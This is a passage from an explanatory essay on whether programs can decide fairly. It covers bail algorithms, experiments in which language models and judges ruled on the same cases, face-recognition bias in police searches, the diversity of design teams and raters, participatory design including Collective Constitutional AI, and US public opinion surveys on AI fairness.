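The rule in the last row satisfies demographic parity and keeps more than 90% of the gain, but it would require different thresholds for different races, which a court might not allow.

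Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated in 2022 that about two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York City came from judges releasing white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same risk of misconduct. A similar analysis found that a sophisticated algorithm's bail recommendations in the city also discriminated against Black defendants, even though race was not among its inputs.

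Some judges may predict defendants' risk well. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes about that risk, according to Courthouse News. The true share may be much higher, but the estimate doesn't establish that a program would outperform every judge.

The gains have also only been simulated. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly before judges returned to their old habits. Missed appearances and new crimes increased instead of falling. Kentucky's tool was simpler than the New York program and judges could overrule it, so the result is weak evidence about how well a program could predict. But it shows that much of a predicted gain can disappear in practice.

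### Judges and language models on the same cases

Researchers have recently begun giving language models cases that judges had already decided in experiments. In one such experiment, Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 American federal judges to rule on an appeal based on a real war crimes trial. A military commander had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the judges had to decide whether a conviction required proof that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half of the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half received one that supported overturning it. The researchers also varied the defendant's attitude, which had no bearing on the legal question. Some judges read that he regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and others read that he publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

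Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same case 25 times in each of the four versions. Spamann and Klöhn had also tried it on 91 law students. These percentages, worked out from the published differences between the groups, are the shares that upheld the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
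| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When the precedent supported conviction, all the judges upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction, but most overturned the sympathetic man's. The students and GPT-4o treated the two men much the same. No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their own rulings, which GPT-4o never did.

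The table supports a weaker claim than Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly. Even when the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 76 percent of runs, while 60 percent of students upheld it. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o tends to uphold lower-court decisions. The precedent was also persuasive, not binding, so judges were free to depart from it, and each percentage for the judges is based on ten or fewer people.

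The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a case about a woman badly injured while a friend was driving. A court had valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law didn't, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some were told they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were told they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where the woman and her friend both lived.

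The judges chose the prescribed law only 52 percent of the time. Several judges decided each version, so the experiment also served as a small noise audit. In one version, 54 percent of judges chose Nebraska law and the rest chose Kansas law, a choice that made a $500,000 difference to the injured woman. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the case 200 times on GPT-5, which chose the prescribed law every time, as did Gemini 3 Pro. Sympathy had no measurable effect on the judges or the models here.

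GPT-4.1 did less well. It was perfectly consistent, always choosing the law of the state where the two people lived, but that choice was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Posner and Saran cite experiments by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some other models answered as many as half of the legal questions inconsistently, even at the least random setting.

### Whether following the rules made the models fairer

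GPT-5 did better at treating like cases alike, since two people with the same injuries and facts would have received the same damages. Whether those damages would have been fair depends on whether the cap was fair. The judges' departures from the prescribed law leaned against the cap, which they applied in 31 percent of cases when the law called for it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down because it violated the right to a jury trial.

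Some of the departures may not have been errors. South Dakota's test lists several connections for a judge to weigh, including where the injury happened. Posner and Saran doubt that the test always leads to the state where both people lived. If they are right, GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with the researchers' reading of the law.

A good defense of GPT-5 is that the legislators who passed the cap on damages must have foreseen cases like this woman's, since a cap affects only people whose injuries are worth more than the cap. Aristotle wanted judges to correct a law in cases the lawmaker hadn't foreseen, so his argument doesn't apply here. A judge who avoids the cap is overruling the legislators, and most of the judges never mentioned the cap's effect on her in their opinions. Another plaintiff with the same injuries, but a judge who viewed caps differently, would receive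 a third as much and wouldn't find out the reason.

Posner doubts that strict rule-following makes a good judge. In a lecture in April 2026, he pointed out that law students apply the law in the same rigid way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also argued that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* That objection is sound, but the war crimes experiment suggests that judges' stated reasons may not be what produced their decisions either.

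Many legal questions have no set answer to score anyone against. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, and people from different backgrounds may answer differently. Christopher Buccafusco and colleagues at Duke University compared chatbots' answers with people's in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that the chatbots performed well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others. A chatbot that matched the average answer exactly would still leave out the disagreement among people, which a jury of 12 has to argue through.

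Models can also be less consistent than people on moral questions. In a 2025 study, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave several language models and a representative sample of Americans the same moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way. An official who asked such a model whether to remove a child from a home, and then whether to leave the child there, might get "no" both times. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so developers may have introduced them by accident and could perhaps remove them. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

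### Bias without noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a standard formula to show how bias and noise combine:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose judges' sentences are one month too long on average, with a standard deviation of 12 months. Their average squared error is 1² + 12² = 145. A program that makes every sentence exactly six months too long has an average squared error of only 36. By this measure the program is far more accurate, but every defendant serves six extra months, including the many who would have received a shorter sentence from a judge. If the program added the six months only for defendants from one group, it would remove most of the noise but create a large disparity between groups.

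A program trained on judges' decisions can learn a prejudice that most of them share, though their individual quirks largely cancel out across thousands of files. The New York bail program predicted whether defendants would return to court instead of directly copying judges' decisions. But it still learned only from defendants whom judges had released, and it relied on arrest records. Language models learn from judges' published opinions, which may be why GPT-4o reproduced the formal reasoning in the war crimes case without the sympathy that influenced the judges.

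### Whether a program is easier to correct

A six-month error that affects everyone is at least easy to find and remove, whereas a court with a hundred inconsistent judges has to correct each of them. Mullainathan, who worked on both the CV experiment and the study of the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs, made a similar argument in 2019. To detect discrimination by employers, he and Bertrand had to invent thousands of applications and wait for calls back. They could estimate only an average across employers, because no single manager had received enough applications to judge. For the hospital program, the researchers needed only its scores and the patients' records, and the developer could correct it by changing what it predicted, but there is no similar way to retrain a thousand managers.

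An auditor can also test a program for discrimination by changing only the name on an application and running the program again. A manager may not know whether she would have interviewed the same applicant under another name, and she can't run the same test on herself because she remembers the first application. Mullainathan, Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sunstein argued in 2018 that programs could therefore make discrimination easier to prove in court, provided that the law requires organisations to keep the data and the models and to let others examine them.

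That condition often isn't met, as the secrecy around the COMPAS formula shows. Language models are also harder to audit than a scoring formula because their answers are unstable. A developer who finds a bias must still be willing to correct it.

Human decisions can also be measured. The asylum and bail studies used ordinary court records and relied on courts having assigned cases more or less at random. An agency that keeps its caseworkers could occasionally give several of them the same file and compare their answers, as the insurance company did with its underwriters.

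## Whose experiences design teams include

A manager's blind spots affect the people she interviews, but if she helps design a screening program, they may affect everyone who applies. Many people therefore want design teams to draw on a wider range of experiences. A team can do so by hiring developers from varied backgrounds, collecting data about more kinds of people, or letting the people a system will affect take part in its design. A team can do any of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different, though public debate often treats them as one proposal.

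### Where a missing experience matters

Experience already matters when a team decides which problem to solve. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) mentions software meant to set fairer school start times in Boston. Its designers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. Those people objected, and the city never adopted the software. For example, a timetable that treats every racial group alike can still be unworkable for a parent whose shift starts before the school opens.

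The choice of what to predict can go wrong in a similar way. The hospital program predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their need for care. Anyone who had put off seeing a doctor could have told its developers that a patient with low bills may be very ill.

Some faults in data collection never affect people of average height with light skin. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software, and its *FRTE Demographics* gives two examples. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and operators may not adjust a camera for someone very tall or very short. Either fault can stop the software from matching two photos of the same person.

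Teams also choose how to measure fairness. Lee and colleagues cite research in which some groups wanted tasks assigned at random, while others wanted everyone's preferences satisfied to a similar degree. A team of healthy people might well consider it fair for a warehouse program to assign heavy loads at random, even though a worker with a bad back would get as many as anyone else.

Testers can miss faults that affect people unlike those in their test data. One face recognition system scored 97.35 percent on a standard collection of celebrity photos. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that the collection was an estimated 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white, so the score was weak evidence of how well the system would recognise Black women.

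### The threshold on a police database

British police use facial recognition software to compare photos of suspects with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software reports a possible match when two faces are similar enough to pass a threshold. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned test that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

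Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that searches for people who weren't in the database still produced a match 0.04 percent of the time for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. These figures come from a test at a lower threshold, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and the authorities refused to say which threshold the police were using.

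The software did well on another measure. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the software found the right person in more than 99 percent of searches when that person's photo was in the database. A tester who looked only at that figure would have found nothing wrong.

The police forces that complained knew how losing a lead can harm an investigation. Wilding and Boffey mention no consultation with people who might be wrongly matched. Even the data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late 2025, as its deputy commissioner complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The lower threshold has some merit, because a missed match may leave a violent offender free. But the fall from 56 to 14 percent doesn't show how many of the lost matches were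 correct, which anyone weighing missed matches against wrongful ones would need to know.

The government has since bought different software. According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), it searches accurately at settings where its performance doesn't vary significantly between demographic groups. The police may still change those settings, so it remains unclear who has a say in the threshold.

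### Whether diverse developers build fairer programs

Buolamwini and Gebru cite research showing that face recognition software developed in Asia tended to work better on Asian faces, and Western software on Western faces. Developers may build programs that suit people like themselves, but they may also have more photos of people from their own region, and that alone could explain the difference.

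Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment to separate these explanations in *Biased Programmers?*. They asked roughly 400 machine learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's maths scores from biographical facts on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers compared the programs' predictions for 20,000 people with their real scores. They also changed a person's recorded gender, and nothing else, to see whether the prediction changed.

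Some engineers received data on a representative sample of people. Others received what a summary of *Biased Programmers?* calls a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. The researchers assigned engineers to four groups at random:

| What engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Biased data | Used as the comparison |
| Representative data | Less bias |
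| Biased data and a reminder that programs can be biased | More accurate, but mainly because predictions varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Biased data, the reminder and a short technical guide to correcting the data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most didn't follow it and did worse than those who got only the reminder |

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, gives the opposite impression, although the article reports that individual engineers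 were about equally biased.

Mixed teams did have one advantage. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. Suppose two programs have the same mean squared error E, neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors have a correlation of r. The mean squared error of their averaged predictions is

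E × (1 + r)/2.

Averaging the scores of two equally accurate programs halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10 percent if the correlation is 0.8. If both programs underestimate women's scores by five points, their average will too. A mixed team may therefore make smaller errors without being less biased.

The experiment tested only one stage of design. Cowgill and colleagues had already chosen the problem, the target and the data, so the engineers had no chance to question those choices. Only about 5 percent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to show much about them.

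### Whether diverse data make programs fairer

Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They wanted a test set balanced by sex and skin type, so they collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs' error rates were:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
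| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A less balanced test would have hidden much of the problem. One US government collection was meant to be geographically diverse, but 59.4 percent of the people in it were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's program had kept its error rate for each group from the more balanced test, its overall error rate on this collection would have been about 2.2 percent instead of 6.3 percent.

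The companies didn't disclose their training data, so the study can't prove that unbalanced data caused the gaps. Buolamwini and Gebru also looked into whether poor photos could explain them. South Africa's photos were consistent in pose and lighting and included many lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, yet all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women. The companies were evidently able to correct much of the fault once researchers had measured it. When Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three programs for a 2019 paper, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

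Most later tests have been of face recognition, which is a different task from classifying sex. NIST (2019) found that the programs with the smallest demographic gaps in database searches were also among the most accurate, so fairness need not have reduced accuracy. But some programs still have very large gaps. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. In another, it was 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. In a third, the rate was never more than three times that for East European women.

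A search is more likely to produce a false match if the database contains more people who resemble the person in the photo. NIST's database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. That difference might make false matches about 3.4 times as likely for East Asian women, but not 200 times. The database held only 10,675 West African women, so group size can't explain any of their higher false match rate.

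The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) treats unbalanced training data as one of several causes of such gaps. Developers would struggle to balance millions of photos taken from the internet, partly because it is unclear which groups to balance. Most tests use a few broad categories, so they don't show whether a program works equally well for Korean and Vietnamese faces.

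Better data also can't prevent misuse. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after software matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. By March 2026, the wrongful arrests of at least nine people in the United States, including Gatlin, had been traced to face recognition. Most of them were Black.

### Who labels the examples

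Many programs learn from examples that people have labelled. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts offensive and more likely to call posts in African American English offensive. Training usually uses the label that most raters chose, so what a program learns can depend on who the raters are.

Suppose 25 people judge whether a comment is abusive. Four in five members of group A think it is, perhaps because they have often had such comments aimed at them. Only two in five members of group B agree.

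| Panel | "Abusive" votes from A | "Abusive" votes from B | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from A, 20 from B | 4 | 8 | 12 of 25 | Acceptable |
| 10 from A, 15 from B | 8 | 6 | 14 of 25 | Abusive |

The label is reversed even though nobody changed their mind and group B has a majority on both panels. Choosing different individuals can also reverse it. If all five members of group A on the first panel happened to consider the comment abusive, the total would be 13 and the label would change, even with the same number of people from each group.

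*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes the choice of raters explicit. The system first learns how each rater in an existing dataset tends to judge comments. An operator then specifies a jury of 12, such as six men and six women with a set number from each racial group. The system picks matching raters, predicts how each would rate a new comment on a scale from 0 to 4, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with other matching raters so that the result depends less on which individuals it picked.

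The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. If p is the number of seats each group has now and p* is the number it would have, the system minimises the sum of (p − p*)² over all groups, provided the new jury reaches the opposite result. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1, and the predicted ratings are 2 for group A and 0.6 for group B. A jury with three members from A and nine from B gives an average of 0.95. Moving one seat from B to A raises the average to 1.07, which reverses the decision.

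A conventional program trained on the same dataset predicted some raters' ratings much less accurately than others'. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65. Most of the improvement came from information about individual raters. Across all raters, information about their groups reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, and adding information about each person reduced it to 0.61. A rater's background therefore helps predict their ratings, but members of the same group also disagree a great deal.

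When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for an imaginary platform, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. The new juries changed 14 percent of the decisions. This doesn't show that the decisions improved, because people disagree about the right answers. An operator could also choose a jury to get the result she wants, although she would have to do so openly. And because the jurors are simulated, they can't hear an argument and change their minds as real jurors can.

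### Letting affected people design the system

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors and chooses an organisation to receive each donation. Its staff often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations to design a fairer method.

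Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in facts such as poverty rate, distance and time since the last donation. A program used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose whichever model represented them better. For every new donation, each person's chosen model ranks all the possible recipients. A recipient ranked kth out of m gets m − k points, and a dispatcher chooses from the 12 with the highest totals.

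On average, the participants wanted staff to have 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Only three staff members took part, so each had about five times as many votes as someone from a recipient organisation. Weights like these can change the outcome. Suppose a staff member ranks a nearby pantry first, a shelter second and a school third, while a volunteer ranks the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. With equal votes, the shelter wins by three points to the pantry's two. If the staff member's vote counts five times, the pantry wins by ten points to seven.

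*WeBuildAI* reports a test of the finished system on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff decisions | Participants' system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Typical poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Typical distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

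On paper, the system did better than staff on every measure. But choosing recipients at random reduced inequality even further, to 32, and the researchers didn't test a formula that a developer wrote alone. Participation may therefore explain less of the improvement than the table suggests, since almost any systematic method might have spread donations more evenly than busy staff did.

There is better evidence that participation gave the charity information it lacked. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. Most participants came to trust the charity more, but one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

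Anthropic tried public participation on a larger scale with a language model. It trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for choosing between answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. A statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other scores only 0.38, so it fails even if the first group is twice as large and 77 percent of all participants support it.

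About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and maths tests. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. It also gave more substantive answers to controversial questions that evidence can settle, such as whether the moon landing was faked.

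This result is promising for public participation, but it doesn't show that the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it did so, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow individual principles. Difficult decisions most need guidance when principles conflict, but the constitution didn't explain what to do in those cases.

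### When consultation falls short

People may also object to how an organisation consults them. Taking part takes time, and the busiest people may have the most to say. The 23 participants from 412 Food Rescue received $10 an hour, and eight left after the first few sessions because their schedules or jobs had changed.

Consultation may also give people no power. Amsterdam's welfare recipients called for an end to Smart Check, but the city went ahead with its pilot. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, participants' priorities became part of the formula, although a dispatcher still made the final choice. In 2020, Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses consultation to make a system look legitimate without letting anyone change it.

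The people consulted may not resemble those affected. All but one of the participants in Pittsburgh were white, and none were clients of the food banks. The researchers explained that the charity had no contact details for clients and that clients knew little about how the food arrived, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Huang and colleagues excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI and couldn't balance their sample by race. They also decided which proposals to remove as irrelevant and how to reword the rest.

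Even a representative group can overrule a minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues' voting method protects the smaller of two broad groups, but not a few people who vote like everyone else on most subjects. For example, if 20 deaf participants voted like the other participants on everything except captions, the method would not treat them as a separate group.

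These objections are reasons to consult people better rather than leave them out. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) argues that participation is crucial for public systems because they use public resources and are supposed to serve the public. That argument would hold even if participation never made a program more accurate.

### Whether social position affects what people notice

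Huang and colleagues also support participation because the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. Philosophers call a more general form of this idea standpoint theory. In 1983, Nancy Hartsock adapted Marx's view that workers can understand capitalism in ways business owners can't, and argued that women's work gives them a similar insight into a society run by men. Patricia Hill Collins later described how Black women who worked in white families' homes had to understand their employers' lives, while their employers had no need to understand theirs.

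The standpoint theorist Sandra Harding argued that researchers should begin their questions from the lives of disadvantaged people, because a group whose members all share an assumption may never notice it. Standpoint theorists don't usually claim that disadvantaged people are right about everything, or that belonging to a group automatically gives someone insight. People have to work out what they can learn from their experiences, often together with others in the same position.

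Buolamwini has described how face-detection software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A light-skinned colleague using the same software would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis programs on 1,270 photos and published the error rates, so anyone could check their conclusion instead of accepting it because of who they were.

Critics commonly ask why we should trust disadvantaged people's view over anyone else's if everybody sees the world from a limited position. This objection is known as the bias paradox. Often we don't have to take anyone's view on trust, because a person's experience can suggest where to look for problems and a test can show whether she was right. This answer works less well for choices that no test can settle, such as how much weight a food charity should give to poverty compared with distance.

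Other critics doubt that a group has a single standpoint. Women differ by race, class and politics, and the raters in the jury learning study differed widely within their groups. A company that hires one disabled developer to represent disabled people has probably misunderstood standpoint theory and overlooked how much disabled people differ from one another.

Cassandra Pinnick has objected that standpoint theorists lack evidence that their approach leads to better research. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues partly supports her objection, since women and members of minorities didn't write less biased programs. But being a woman gives an engineer no special insight into the maths scores of 20,000 people she doesn't know, and the engineers couldn't change the data they were given. A better test of the theory would let different teams choose the problem, the target and the data.

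Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò sympathises with the theory's basic claims but worries about how organisations apply it. They often defer to whichever member of a disadvantaged group is already in the room, and that person tends to be one of the group's better-off members. In Pittsburgh, the staff who spoke for food bank clients weren't clients themselves. They may have known a great deal about the clients' needs, but no client was there to correct them.

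## What the public believes

In November 2021, Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 US adults from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022) report in *AI and Human Enhancement* that 30 percent thought people could design AI programs that consistently make fair decisions in complex situations. 28 percent thought this was not possible, and 41 percent were not sure.

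Men were more likely than women to think that AI programs can be designed to make fair decisions consistently in complex situations (38 percent versus 22 percent). Women were more often unsure (46 percent versus 35 percent). That leaves about 27 percent of men and 32 percent of women who thought it impossible. Among people who took a side, a majority of men but a minority of women thought fair programs were possible.

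These answers are now five years old and predate ChatGPT by a year. The survey described AI as programs that learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Few respondents can have been thinking of a program that reads a claimant's letter and drafts a ruling. Pew repeated some of its questions in August 2024, but *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) discusses no new answers to this one.

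### What "not sure" may mean

The simplest explanation for why 41 percent were unsure is that many people knew little about AI. In the same survey, 42 percent of those who had heard nothing about police use of facial recognition were unsure whether it was a good idea, compared with 13 percent of those who had heard a lot. People who had heard a lot were only slightly more likely to think it a good idea (47 percent against 41 percent), but much more likely to think it a bad one (40 percent against 16 percent). If people who were unsure about fair programs learned more, many of them might become skeptical.

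A confident answer doesn't prove knowledge either. In July 2026, researchers led by a team at Rutgers University asked 5,154 US adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59 percent of all respondents. Yet daily users got only 49 percent of the statements right, and the whole sample got 48 percent. Random guessing would average 50 percent. Men's greater certainty in Pew's survey may therefore reflect a greater willingness to give a definite answer.

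Some people may have answered "not sure" because "consistently" can mean every time or only more often than human officials do, and they couldn't tell which Pew meant.

According to Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, 40 percent of Americans in 2018 thought that programs could make decisions free from human bias, and 58 percent thought that programs would always reflect their designers' biases. Almost everybody took a side, presumably because the question offered no "not sure" option. The 40 percent isn't directly comparable to the 30 percent who answered "possible" in 2021, because the later question asked about fairness rather than bias and let people avoid choosing. If everyone had chosen a side in 2021, the share answering "possible" could have been anywhere from 30 to 71 percent.

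A well-informed person might also decline to choose, because she knows that calibration and equal error rates conflict and thinks the answer depends on which of them a particular decision calls for. Probably few respondents had followed the research that closely, but they could still doubt that one answer fits parole, mortgages and school places.

The survey results don't distinguish between these groups. Pew could separate them by asking people who choose "not sure" why, or by defining "fair" for a random half of the sample. If many fewer people in that half were unsure, the wording would explain much of the 41 percent.

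### Whose experiences people think designers consider

Pew also asked in 2021 how well the people who design AI programs take the experiences and views of six groups into account. About half of Americans thought designers did this at least somewhat well for men (51 percent) and for White adults (48 percent). Twelve percent thought designers did badly for men, about twice as many thought so for women, and a third thought so for Black or Hispanic adults.

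People's answers varied partly with their own race or ethnicity. Forty-seven percent of Black adults thought designers did not take Black people's experiences into account well, compared with 39 percent of Asian, 35 percent of Hispanic and 29 percent of White adults. White adults were the most likely to be unsure, even about White people, perhaps because they had had less reason to think about it. Forty-five percent of them were unsure, compared with 30 percent of Black, 28 percent of Hispanic and 21 percent of Asian adults.

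In 2024, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and to 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among the authors and speakers at 21 conferences. The table gives the share who thought designers took each group's experiences into account at least somewhat well:

| Group | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 75% |
| Women | 27% | 44% |
| White adults | 40% | 73% |
| Asian adults | 25% | 50% |
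| Black adults | 19% | 27% |
| Hispanic adults | 17% | 25% |

Pew kept the wording the same, so the public's answers can be compared over time. The share who thought designers gave good consideration to men's experiences fell by nine percentage points in three years, and the share who thought the same about White adults' experiences fell by eight. The experts' answers represent only those who replied, and too few Black and Hispanic experts replied for Pew to report their views separately.

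Half of the male experts thought designers took women's experiences into account well, but only 27 percent of the female experts did. The gap was smaller among the public, where 33 percent of men and 22 percent of women thought so. Even if the female experts are right, the resulting programs aren't necessarily biased against women, since Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female engineers wrote less biased programs.

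### Trust in particular decisions

In Pew's 2024 survey, 55 percent of experts and the same share of the public were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI. But about half of the experts expected to one day trust AI to make important decisions for them, compared with 13 percent of the public.

Two years later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trusted AI to do various things. Thirty-two percent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23 percent trusted it that much to make ethical ones. YouGov also asked how AI compares with people who do a job professionally, both now and in ten years:

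| Task | Better now | Worse now | Better in ten years | Worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing job candidates | 12% | 50% | 17% | 42% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 57% | 13% | 52% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% | 13% | 56% |

Each person rated a random 15 of the 22 tasks, so only about 750 people rated each one, and differences of two or three points may be due to chance. People rated AI more highly on some tasks, and 47 percent thought it already translated languages better than professionals. But they expected its ethical decisions to improve little over a decade.

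In July 2026, YouGov reported that 11 percent of Americans trusted AI to make ethical decisions and 73 percent did not. A poll that spring had found about twice as much trust, but the difference may be due to the wording of the questions. In July, respondents seem to have been asked whether they trusted AI, while in the spring they were asked how much. People who trust AI "a fair amount" may hesitate to say that they trust it.

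The survey led by Rutgers asked people what role AI should have in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 percent thought it should play no part. Thirty-four percent would let it assist with hiring and 26 percent with parole. The respondents came from an online panel that was not a random sample. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but people who join online panels may still see AI differently from people who don't.

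Opinion on AI in hiring has also been slow to change. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share answering "worse" hardly changed for hiring recommendations, but fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice.

People can think a program works and still consider it unfair. In its 2018 survey, Pew Research Center asked Americans about a score that businesses might compile from people's online behaviour to decide whom to offer loans. Fifty-four percent thought it would be effective, but only 32 percent thought it would be fair to consumers. About half thought a risk score for parole would be fair, yet 56 percent considered it unacceptable. Some of them objected on much the same grounds as Eric Loomis, including a woman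 who wrote that "you're determining a person's future based on another person's choices".

The racial group most suspicious of a program varied by program. Sixty-one percent of Black adults thought the parole score was unfair, compared with 49 percent of White adults and 38 percent of Hispanic adults. But 45 percent of Black adults and 47 percent of Hispanic adults thought the finance score was fair, compared with 25 percent of White adults.

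These surveys are good evidence of what Americans will accept and where they want a person in charge, but they can't establish whether anyone can design a fair program. Most respondents have never seen a program's error rates, and one may take "AI" to mean a scoring formula while another takes it to mean a chatbot.

### What makes a decision seem fair

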